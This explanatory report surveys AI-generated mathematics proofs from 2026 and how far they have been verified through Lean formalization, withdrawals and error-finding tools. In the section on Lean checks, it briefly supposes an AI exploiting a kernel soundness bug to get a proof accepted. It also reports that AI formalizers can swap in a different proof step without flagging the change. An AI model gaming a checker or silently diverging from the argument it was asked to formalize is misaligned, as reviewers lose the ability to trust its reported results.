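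Other specialists had studied the argument by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University explained that a partial result could matter so much because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, but a large share of them need only some fixed zero-free strip.

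Number theorists had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had pioneered. This is almost the opposite of Moshkovitz's experience with the Unique Games proof. A synthesis can still be hard to find, and here the experts who had developed some of the ideas had not seen that they fitted together.

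The result was also easy to build on because it used familiar ingredients. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* soon lowered the boundary slightly, from 0.875 to 0.8748867. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also widened the zero-free region by adjusting parameters in OpenAI's argument. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) took a different approach and reached the much weaker constant 599/600. Its author supplied the idea, OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

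Terence Tao posted a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros do not exist. He was more interested in understanding the argument than in improving the constant. A day later, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to use AI to explore such arguments through a related classical problem. He wanted to find ways for AI to add to human understanding instead of replacing it.

### The full Riemann hypothesis

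The 7/8 theorem and its small refinements were the best results on the zeta function's zeros for just over six weeks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

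The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Unlike the typical October result, this was a collaboration. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

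The code came without a readable version of the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the zeros lie on the line, but they don't know why in any useful sense. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), responded to the news with "Amazing!" and in the next sentence repeated what he tells students, that the goal is understanding and not being first to prove something "by button pressing".

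The November theorem is far stronger than the October one for the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. But people can read the October proof, and its approach remains useful for functions that the November theorem does not cover. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes mathematicians turning to the next, more general conjecture, which they are again approaching by widening a zero-free region.

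### L = BPL

Computer scientists measure memory as well as time. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. The program can read its input any number of times but cannot write on it. Recording one position in a list of a million entries takes about 20 bits, and the program can store only a fixed number of such positions or counters.

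BPL is the corresponding class for programs that can also flip coins. The program must give the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every input. Running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote can make a wrong answer as unlikely as desired.

Random choices seem to help a program with little memory decide whether a maze has a route from A to B. The program can't mark the junctions it has visited, because that would take one bit for each junction. But it can wander at random, remembering only its position and how many steps it has taken. In a maze with n junctions, a random walk of around n³ steps will very probably reach B if there is a route.

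Removing the coins without using much more memory is hard. For a thousand junctions, n³ is a billion steps. A program without coins could try every possible sequence of turns, but keeping track of which sequence it was on would take at least a billion bits. In 2005, Omer Reingold solved the maze problem without coins, using only logarithmic memory. For BPL as a whole, the long-standing general method needed about (log n)^(3/2) memory. With a million entries, that is about 89 units, compared with 20 for log n, ignoring constant factors.

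OpenAI's manuscript proves that L = BPL. This means that if a program that flips coins can solve a problem in logarithmic memory, a program that doesn't flip coins can too. Randomness can still be convenient, because the program without coins may need several times as much memory and far more time.

Aaronson ranked this second among the great conjectures about removing randomness, after the analogous one about polynomial time. Its truth "was never in serious doubt", he wrote, though a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. Experts were impressed that there was a proof at all.

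In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had access to a suitable table of ordinary bits. The release contains a proof that it can, though most specialists had expected the opposite. The proof gives no efficient way to construct the table, which limits the result's use.

### The Boone–Higman conjecture

A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Mathematicians often describe a group by listing basic moves and rules about which sequences of them have no overall effect. A group is finitely presented if a finite list of moves and rules is enough to describe it.

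The word problem for a group is to decide whether a given sequence of moves has no effect. It is easy for walks on a square grid, because a walk ends where it began exactly when it has as many steps left as right and as many up as down. For some finitely presented groups, however, no algorithm can solve the word problem.

There is a kind of group for which an algorithm always exists. A group is simple if adding any new rule makes it collapse completely, so that every sequence has no effect. (A rule that already follows from the old ones does not count as new.) For a finitely presented simple group, a computer can run two searches side by side:

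1. It lists everything that follows from the rules and stops if the given sequence turns out to have no effect.
2. It adds the rule that the sequence has no effect, lists the consequences, and stops if the whole group collapses.

One of the searches must eventually succeed, which answers the question. The same method works for any group that has finitely many basic moves and is contained in a finitely presented simple group.

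William Boone and Graham Higman conjectured in the 1970s that every group with finitely many basic moves and a solvable word problem sits inside a finitely presented simple group. They proved a weaker version, in which the group sits inside a simple group that sits inside a finitely presented group. OpenAI's manuscript proves the full conjecture. As a result, asking whether a computer can solve the word problem for such a group is equivalent to asking whether the group sits inside a finitely presented simple group, which is a purely algebraic question.

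Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist who contributed to the Proofs and Prompts collection, was surprised that the proof gives more than the conjecture asked for. The larger simple group can satisfy type F∞, a much stronger finiteness condition that extends finite presentation to every higher dimension.

### Thompson's group F

Richard Thompson introduced the group F in the 1960s. Its elements are ways of stretching and squeezing the interval from 0 to 1. Each element divides the interval at fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 1/2, 3/4 or 5/8, and scales each piece by a power of 2. For example, one element squeezes the first half into the first quarter, slides the third quarter into the second, and stretches the last quarter over the second half.

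The famous question about F is whether it is amenable. A group is amenable if it contains finite sets that the basic moves hardly disturb. The group of moves on a square grid is amenable. In a block of 100 by 100 points, a step to the right pushes only 100 of the 10,000 points out of the block, and larger blocks lose an even smaller share. A group whose moves branch like a tree is not amenable, because most of the points in any finite piece of a tree are near that piece's edge. John von Neumann drew this distinction while studying paradoxes in which a ball is cut into a few pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size, which requires a group that is not amenable.

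The usual tests did not settle whether F is amenable. The quickest way to show that a group is not amenable is to find a tree-like group inside it, but F contains none. F also cannot be built from simpler amenable groups by the standard constructions. Over the years mathematicians announced proofs of both answers, but none held up.

The October manuscript proves that F is not amenable, using a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a fixed amount. In a provisional search, Xie found no earlier use of that theorem for this kind of question. This suggests that the proof, like the quasi-Riemann proof, combined existing ingredients that nobody had brought together.

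Wu had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT before friends began sending him the same PDF. He thought its group theory section "looked unreal". The section contained almost all the major open problems in his field, but not the Whitehead conjecture. He had expected this perhaps a year later. Some colleagues were telling each other that the solved problems in their own fields had not been so important, but Wu felt he was already past that stage.

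Henry Wilton cared about at least a dozen of the solved problems, including Boone–Higman. After a quick look, he found that the quality of the writing varied wildly, and he expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from the study of long-run averages. The technique and a paper he and Sabine Braun had published based on it turned up in the solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

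## How far have the proofs been checked?

Saying that a proof "checks out" may mean that every step is valid, that the theorem is the one people had been asking about, or that the speaker understands why it is true. Many of the October results meet only one of these standards. Lean can check whether the steps are valid, but not whether the statement is the intended one, and a proof can pass without anyone having read it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

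### What a Lean check settles

Programmers call Lean's small core program its kernel. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions. A reader who wants to rely on the theorem in the accompanying paper needs to know more than that. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs, gives four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

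1. Does the statement in the code match the statement in the paper? Only someone who knows both Lean and the subject can answer this.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean gets through all of it without an error?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use? A programmer can add any statement as an axiom, including the theorem itself, or write "sorry" to skip a step. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to check.
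4. Does a second kernel, written separately, accept the proof too?

The last question matters because a kernel can have bugs. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through, and its developers published a postmortem in August. An AI system might find and exploit such a flaw to get a file accepted. A second kernel is unlikely to have the same flaw.

Compiling a formal proof can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

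After reading the post, the small website Artificial Wasteland applied all four questions to its own claims. *The Footprint Moved* describes the tests of the 26 Lean files behind those claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Any paper that comes with Lean code could likewise claim more in English than its code proves.

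### How much of the release has Lean code

On 8 October, two days after the release, 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts (about 42%) had a formalized main result. Signal Desk, citing The Verge, attributes the figure to OpenAI. The latest figure, from the Xena post on 12 November, is around 45%, but it counts papers with "some Lean code", and some of that code does not cover the main result. The increase may therefore be smaller than it looks.

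| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 300 of 719, about 42% | Manuscripts whose main result OpenAI described as formalized |
| 12 November | About 45% of 722 | Manuscripts with some Lean code |
| 12 November | About 252 of 290 | Theorems with Lean code that at least states the paper's main theorem |

The last row comes from the post's finding that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That is hard to reconcile with the 300 main results in the October figure. The post's author defends OpenAI on this point, since the company had said only that the code went with the papers. He or she suspects that OpenAI decided to publish while some formalizations were unfinished and included whatever it had.

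If the same proportion holds for all the manuscripts with code, Lean files address the main theorem in about 39% of the release. More than half of the manuscripts therefore depend entirely on human or AI readers to find mistakes.

One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960. The conjecture predicts that multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly a shape fails to be smooth at a point, cannot go down when an algebraic description of the point is extended in a certain well-behaved way. The paper claims to prove this without restrictions. The main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though the Xena post still describes that as an impressive achievement. A reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code might wrongly think a computer had checked the whole conjecture.

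theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mastodon, believes that the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. That hypothesis says, roughly, that a certain kind of algebraic structure captures everything about a shape that survives stretching and bending.

### Do the Lean files state the right theorems?

A small slip can change the meaning of a statement that appears to be the main theorem. The Xena post gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway, because Lean checks only that a statement makes sense.

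No one could prove that version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A slip that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This could weaken a conjecture about the difference between two quantities, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker statement.

Experts make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that a team wrote 50 theorems from the leading journal in Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In another seven cases, the theorem was false as written because the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 fixes, according to the same paper.

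These rates probably overstate the risk for the October theorems, because a completed proof rules out every slip that makes a statement false. But they show that one careful reading of the code by a person is not enough, and for most of the release nobody has published even one such reading. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Several researchers told The Verge that the match was inconsistent. According to the Xena post a month later, the tests had still not been done systematically, though its author had no reason to expect them to fail.

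A statement is easier to check when Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already covers more of its subject. The statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement. By contrast, a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

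The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The author argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, since a list with a group missing or wrongly defined would very likely be false. This reasoning works well for an exact list, but much less well for theorems where a mistake would leave a weaker statement that is still true.

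### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the easier task, an AI gets a fixed formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the statement. In the other, it has to translate the written argument faithfully, definition by definition and step by step. An AI doing the easier task can replace a broken step with a correct one without flagging the change, so the theorem is still proved even though the written proof contains an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof.

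They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No automatic translator can therefore always be right, but a specialist can read nine lines of Lean and decide what they mean. For the October release, this means that a Lean file supports the theorem it states but may not support anything else in the PDF, so anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the paper has to check it separately.

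This happened with a manuscript on a conjecture of Simon Donaldson about four-dimensional shapes with two extra structures. A symplectic form assigns a signed area to every small patch of surface in the shape, and the second structure specifies a quarter turn at every point. The form *tames* the quarter turns if every direction and its turned version span a patch of positive area. It is *compatible* with them if, in addition, turning a patch leaves its area unchanged. Donaldson asked whether a shape with a form that tames the quarter turns must also have a form compatible with those same quarter turns.

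OpenAI formalized the manuscript's main theorem in Lean. It later had to change an additional claim in the manuscript that the Lean code did not cover, but the main theorem was unaffected.

### The withdrawals of 7 October

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after the release are related to the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians describe the higher-dimensional holes in such a shape using objects called classes. A class is called algebraic if it comes from smaller shapes inside the original that are also defined by polynomials. Every algebraic class passes a certain test from calculus. The conjecture is that, conversely, every class that passes the test is a combination of algebraic classes.

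One of the withdrawn manuscripts, dated 18 September, claimed to prove this for some classes that André Weil had singled out as possible counterexamples. These classes occur on abelian eightfolds, which are eight-dimensional analogues of the surface of a doughnut.

The proof went wrong in three steps:

1. One manuscript used the wrong sign in a calculation. The sign should have been −1.
2. The argument needed a certain count to come to zero, and with the correct sign it no longer did. A simpler expression with the same behaviour is 3 − 3s, which is 0 when s is 1 and 6 when s is −1.
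3. The other two manuscripts used a construction that relied on the same calculation, so they lost their proofs as well.

Retraction Watch reported the withdrawals the following day. None of the three manuscripts had a Lean version. A complete formalization would have revealed the mistake, because Lean would have rejected the step in which the count was supposed to vanish.

Nobody has shown that the three theorems are false. The withdrawals leave them without proofs, but someone may yet prove them another way. The 62-page proof is meant to show that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It could also lose its support, because it relies on two new results that no one had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

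### Fourteen revisions

By 10 October, OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts. Counting the withdrawals, that makes 17 of the 722 (about 2.4%) in four days. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for frontier mathematics research. This is fair, since referees often ask human authors to fix a step, and OpenAI posted its corrections publicly and quickly.

But 2.4% is a poor estimate of the share of manuscripts that contain mistakes. People can correct only the errors they find, and specialists could have read only a small part of the collection closely in four days. A group at Stanford has the best evidence on what closer reading reveals.

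### Eleven papers, eleven mistakes

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a program that uses AI models to look for errors in proofs written in ordinary language. Its design assumes that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. One agent splits the proof in half, splits the halves again, and checks the whole proof and every piece for possible errors. Another agent takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to break the proof. The program rejects the proof if the second agent confirms even one serious error.

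The group tested this on attempted solutions to the First Proof problems, of which 35 were valid and 59 were not. They deliberately used a model too weak to solve the problems. When they allowed the program to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, it caught 58% of the invalid ones. This was much better than the 36% caught by asking the same model for 16 opinions and taking a vote, but the program still missed about four in ten invalid proofs.

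They then ran OSVerify on eleven of OpenAI's October preprints, using the stronger GPT-6 Astra, and found a mistake in every one. Liu (2026) adds in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the mistakes were nontrivial, that OpenAI's internal review had missed them, and that experts confirmed them. The preprints included work on unit distances and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The main conclusions of all eleven still held after revision.

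This is the most informative outside check of the release so far, and it supports both optimists and sceptics. Eleven mistakes in eleven papers suggest that errors are common in the manuscripts, but if all eleven main conclusions still hold, most of these errors may be repairable. The sample is small and covers central problems, so it may not represent the other 700. Liu also helped build OSVerify, but this matters less because experts confirmed the findings.

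OSVerify's other results show why a clean report from an AI reviewer means little by itself. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Three leading AI systems found no errors in an early draft over twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify found an error that affected three places in the draft and suggested how to fix them.

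### Unreadable papers and missing citations

Poor writing slows down every kind of human check. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a preprint about consequences of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, describes most of the 722 manuscripts as unreadable and says a journal would give them a "desk reject", meaning an editor would turn them down without sending them to referees. Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the write-up on the topic he knew best made little sense on a quick read. Moshkovitz had a similar complaint about the Unique Games paper, though she admired its mathematics.

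Bad writing makes any mistakes in a proof harder to find, because a referee who can't tell why a step is there will struggle to judge whether it is right. Buzzard said readers can study work that may be wrong, wait for others to study it, or wait for a formalization.

In the survey of 38 result families, Xie also concludes that some of the techniques adapt earlier work that the manuscripts need to acknowledge more closely, and devotes a section to rediscovery without citation. Those judgements are provisional because the literature searches were incomplete. Missing references affect checking as well as credit, because a reader who doesn't know that a step comes from a published theorem has to work out the conditions under which it holds instead of looking them up.

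In October theHigherGeometer quoted a commentator who found most of the papers hard to read even for experts. Some of this difficulty may be easy to fix. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. A rewritten proof needs its own check, since a model can introduce new errors while fixing old ones.

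### The most thoroughly checked result

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis has passed more kinds of checks than any other October theorem discussed here. It has a Lean proof with a short statement, and Leech and colleagues point to a separate repository that replicates the check. Some number theorists have explained the argument and others have adjusted it to lower the constant, which they could hardly have done without working through the details.

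The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November further supported October's theorem about the zeta function. If all the zeros in the critical strip lie on its centre line, none can lie beyond 7/8, so the theorem is true even if OpenAI's 199 pages contain an undiscovered mistake.

Most of the other results have received far less attention. Outside the withdrawn manuscripts, none of the checks described here has overturned a main theorem. That is encouraging, but only a small part of the collection has been read closely.

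### Belief and understanding

Benjamin Friedman, the postdoctoral fellow who objected to the anonymous authorship, has a stricter standard than any of these tests. He writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes claims verified in Lean, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Mathematicians routinely rely on authority. Most who cite a theorem with a long proof haven't read all of it and trust the referees and specialists who have. Lean is a better authority than most in one respect, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the check again. But mathematicians can usually ask someone to explain a human proof, and nobody can yet explain the proofs of many of the October results.

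The commentator whom theHigherGeometer quoted expects this to change. The commentator predicts that people will eventually read the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, and that they will also find and fix bugs in Lean and get better at expressing theorems in it. The commentator warns that each of these things will take time.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, some of Lean's leading experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) worry about enthusiasts' push to have AI translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in Lean and in ordinary language, and they think a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can discover. But they warn that a careless effort would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage.

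## What do the results show about AI's mathematical ability?

In February, Scientific American concluded from the first round of First Proof that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". In October, The New York Times quoted Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that one of OpenAI's new proofs "would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if it had come from a human.

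Most of the mathematicians who commented on the October release accepted that AI can now prove hard theorems, but they disagreed about what sort of ability this is. Kontorovich rates the model level with the best people in the field. Sceptics think it succeeds by patiently combining ideas that other people had already published. Others agree that it solves problems very well but say this is only part of a mathematician's job.

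### The success rate

The 372 result families came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9.3%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", though they note that it is much lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems were different, and a success rate depends on the problems as much as on the solver, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse.

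Suppose a model can solve half of the problems within easy reach and 4% of the hard ones. Its overall rate then depends on the mix:

| | Set of 100 problems | Set of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Within easy reach | 90, of which it solves 45 | 460, of which it solves 230 |
| Hard | 10, of which it solves 0 or 1 | 3,540, of which it solves about 142 |
| Overall rate | About 45% | About 9.3% |

With these invented inputs, the same model can score 45% on one set and 9.3% on another. OpenAI has not explained how it chose the 4,000 problems, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the mix of problems. Henry Wilton wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that information about selection and failures should be "a necessary requirement for any serious scientific discussion of their tools". The October figures were at least an improvement on August, when OpenAI presented ten successes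 without a count of failures, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed.

The results also depend on the effort put into each attempt. In most of the October attempts, a single agent worked from a single prompt, so a failure shows only that the model didn't find a proof under those conditions. The model might have solved more of the remaining problems with some human guidance or with more computing power, as was used for Navier–Stokes in September.

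Mistakes in the proofs would lower the rate, but probably not by much. If one family in ten lost its main result, the rate would fall from 9.3% to 8.4%. The uncertainty about how OpenAI chose the problems is more serious.

The closest earlier figures are Google DeepMind's results on Erdős problems, which were 4 out of 700 in January (0.6%) and 9 out of 353 in May (2.5%). Quanta Magazine describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes those problems unusual so they can judge what AI might do in the rest of mathematics. OpenAI's problems came from many more fields, so the rise from 2.5% to 9.3% is only a rough guide to progress. Still, the release includes 90 problems from the AI-made list of the 500 most important, so easy questions are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

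### Full solutions, special cases and counterexamples

A stricter definition of success gives a lower rate.

| What counts as success | Families | Share of the 372 | Rate out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | About 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Full solutions and special cases | About 334 | 90% | 8.4% |
| Any progress OpenAI thought worth publishing | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |

Leech and colleagues, who write for the website Paradigm 3, present the 63% and 27% as OpenAI's claims about its own results. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than the First Proof scores, which came from outside referees.

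The label "special case" is also a poor guide to importance. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, yet Jared Duker Lichtman ranked its proof above everything else AI had done in mathematics. A full solution to a question few people cared about would count for more in the table, even though number theorists would value it less.

Leech and colleagues also count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the families. This category overlaps with the other two, because a counterexample can settle a conjecture completely. Timothy Gowers commented in May that a system might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. That explanation can't apply to about four fifths of the October families, because they are not counterexamples.

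Luck is also not a good explanation for all of the other fifth. In an account of reading the release, Xiaolei Wu mentions three conjectures that turned out to be false, at least in some cases. One is the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, that two ways of measuring a group's dimension always agree. Another is the Borel conjecture, which is roughly that the loops in certain shapes determine the whole shape, and which fails in dimension 4. To refute a conjecture like these, the model has to construct a suitable group or shape and then prove that it has the required properties, which can be as hard as any other proof.

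### Known ideas and new ones

The sceptical view had already appeared in August, when Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* described one of that month's ten results as ideas from the literature pasted together. The result concerned the soficity problem, the question of whether rearrangements of finite sets can approximate every group as closely as desired. The article attributes the success to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than to a profound leap.

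The main step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". His assessment is more generous than the magazine's because he accepts that combining familiar ideas can be creative.

Roman Sauer's experience in October makes the line between recombination and creativity harder to draw. He begins his reaction with a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. The model used his own favourite trick in two very different October solutions, reapplying it as he does, but to problems where he had not used it. If recombining known tools is a lesser kind of mathematics, then by his own account so is much of the mathematics humans do.

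Other results contain parts that experts did not recognise, such as the code in the Unique Games proof that Dana Moshkovitz found very strange. Even that code sets up the use of a theorem that people had already proved.

The manuscript on equations with solutions in fractions is original in another way, because it avoids the obvious approach. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions would have extended this result to fractions, but nobody found one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does not use such a formula. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, so it is too early to say whether the approach works.

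The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme of originality. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, with a question mark. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by filtering out those with certain divisors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The most celebrated October theorem may therefore be one of the less original ones, judged by the methods used to prove it.

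This may reflect how mathematicians judge originality more than what the model can do. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview with Terence Tao. Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously separate areas. By that standard, finding a new connection counts as much as developing a new type of mathematics.

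The model differs most clearly from human mathematicians in the breadth of its knowledge. In May, it applied a theorem that number theorists knew well to a problem whose specialists mostly did not know it. To make that connection, a person would have to learn both fields or meet the right colleague, and few people have time to do this for hundreds of pairs of fields. Breadth could explain many of the October results even if the model has no special gift for invention.

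eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that after the May result, Thomas Bloom suggested judging an AI proof by whether it has taught people something new about the problem, which is a more useful test than novelty. His answer for unit distances was a "moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory was more useful for such questions than anyone had suspected. Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto went further and thought the paper showed that current models "go beyond just helpers to human mathematicians". The quasi-Riemann proof also passes Bloom's test, since number theorists quickly extended it. It is too early to tell whether most of the other October results do.

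New ideas can also be hard to spot in these papers. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of the August manuscripts introduces its most interesting parts deep in Section 4 "without any fuss or fanfare". A human author would usually advertise them on the first page. The sceptical view rests partly on quick readings, which may miss some of the originality.

### Solving problems and choosing them

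Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, accepts that language models have changed mathematics enormously. But he argues that the goal must always be human understanding, and that mathematicians, besides solving problems from the literature, have to learn a subject well enough to decide which conjectures are good. Still, he thinks the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart is ending, and he finds this sad.

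Sauer thinks that mathematicians who retreat to whatever still seems distinctively human will have a smaller and smaller role. He would rather they expanded their idea of what a mathematician is and does. The retreat has already happened once, since most people considered proving difficult theorems a human strength until this year.

The October release can't settle the argument because it didn't test the skills Williams has in mind. OpenAI gave the model its problems, most of which people had formulated and made famous. The model had to choose intermediate claims and sometimes invent definitions, which is theory-building on a small scale. As far as is known, the release contains no concept like von Neumann's amenability, which other mathematicians adopted and built a subject around. But a concept needs years to become important, and OpenAI didn't ask the model for one.

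Mathematicians also value problems for what they learn while trying to solve them. Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its proof. He said a solution would do little for weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. He thought the problem was valuable mainly as a source of further advances, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. If he is right, a system can get better at solving problems without the field gaining as much as it would have from a human solution.

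That month, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI might finish mathematics altogether. They discuss the comparison with chess and Go, which many people describe as "solved". Tristan Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The comparison works for contests between people and machines over a fixed problem, but less well for mathematics as a whole, because chess has fixed rules and a clear way to win, while mathematicians keep deciding what to ask next.

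The October results were weakest in their explanations. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. As a journal editor, he said, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The poor writing could be a limit of the model or simply a lack of effort by OpenAI. Lance Fortnow got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof from Claude, which suggests that lack of effort is at least part of the reason.

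An event planned by students at the California Institute of Technology could be a better test of AI's ability to explain mathematics. The original plan was a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. Several thousand people signed a letter against it, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the organisers and their critics then agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. The organisers began collecting long proofs that are hard to understand, including one that fills a journal issue of more than 250 pages. They scheduled the event for mid-November, with two more months for some teams to revise their work with mentors. A short, clear proof of an accepted theorem would be evidence of an ability to explain mathematics, which the October release did not show.

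### The proofs of 20 November

The October model had solved none of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and his collaborators announced three major results on one day, all with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists them by how well people had understood them.

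| Result | Authors | State of the proof on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flows under the Euler equations can break down without an outside force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Readable paper and Lean code |
| Flows under the Navier–Stokes equations can do the same | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Lean code and a paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs rewriting |
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form | Alpöge | Lean code only |

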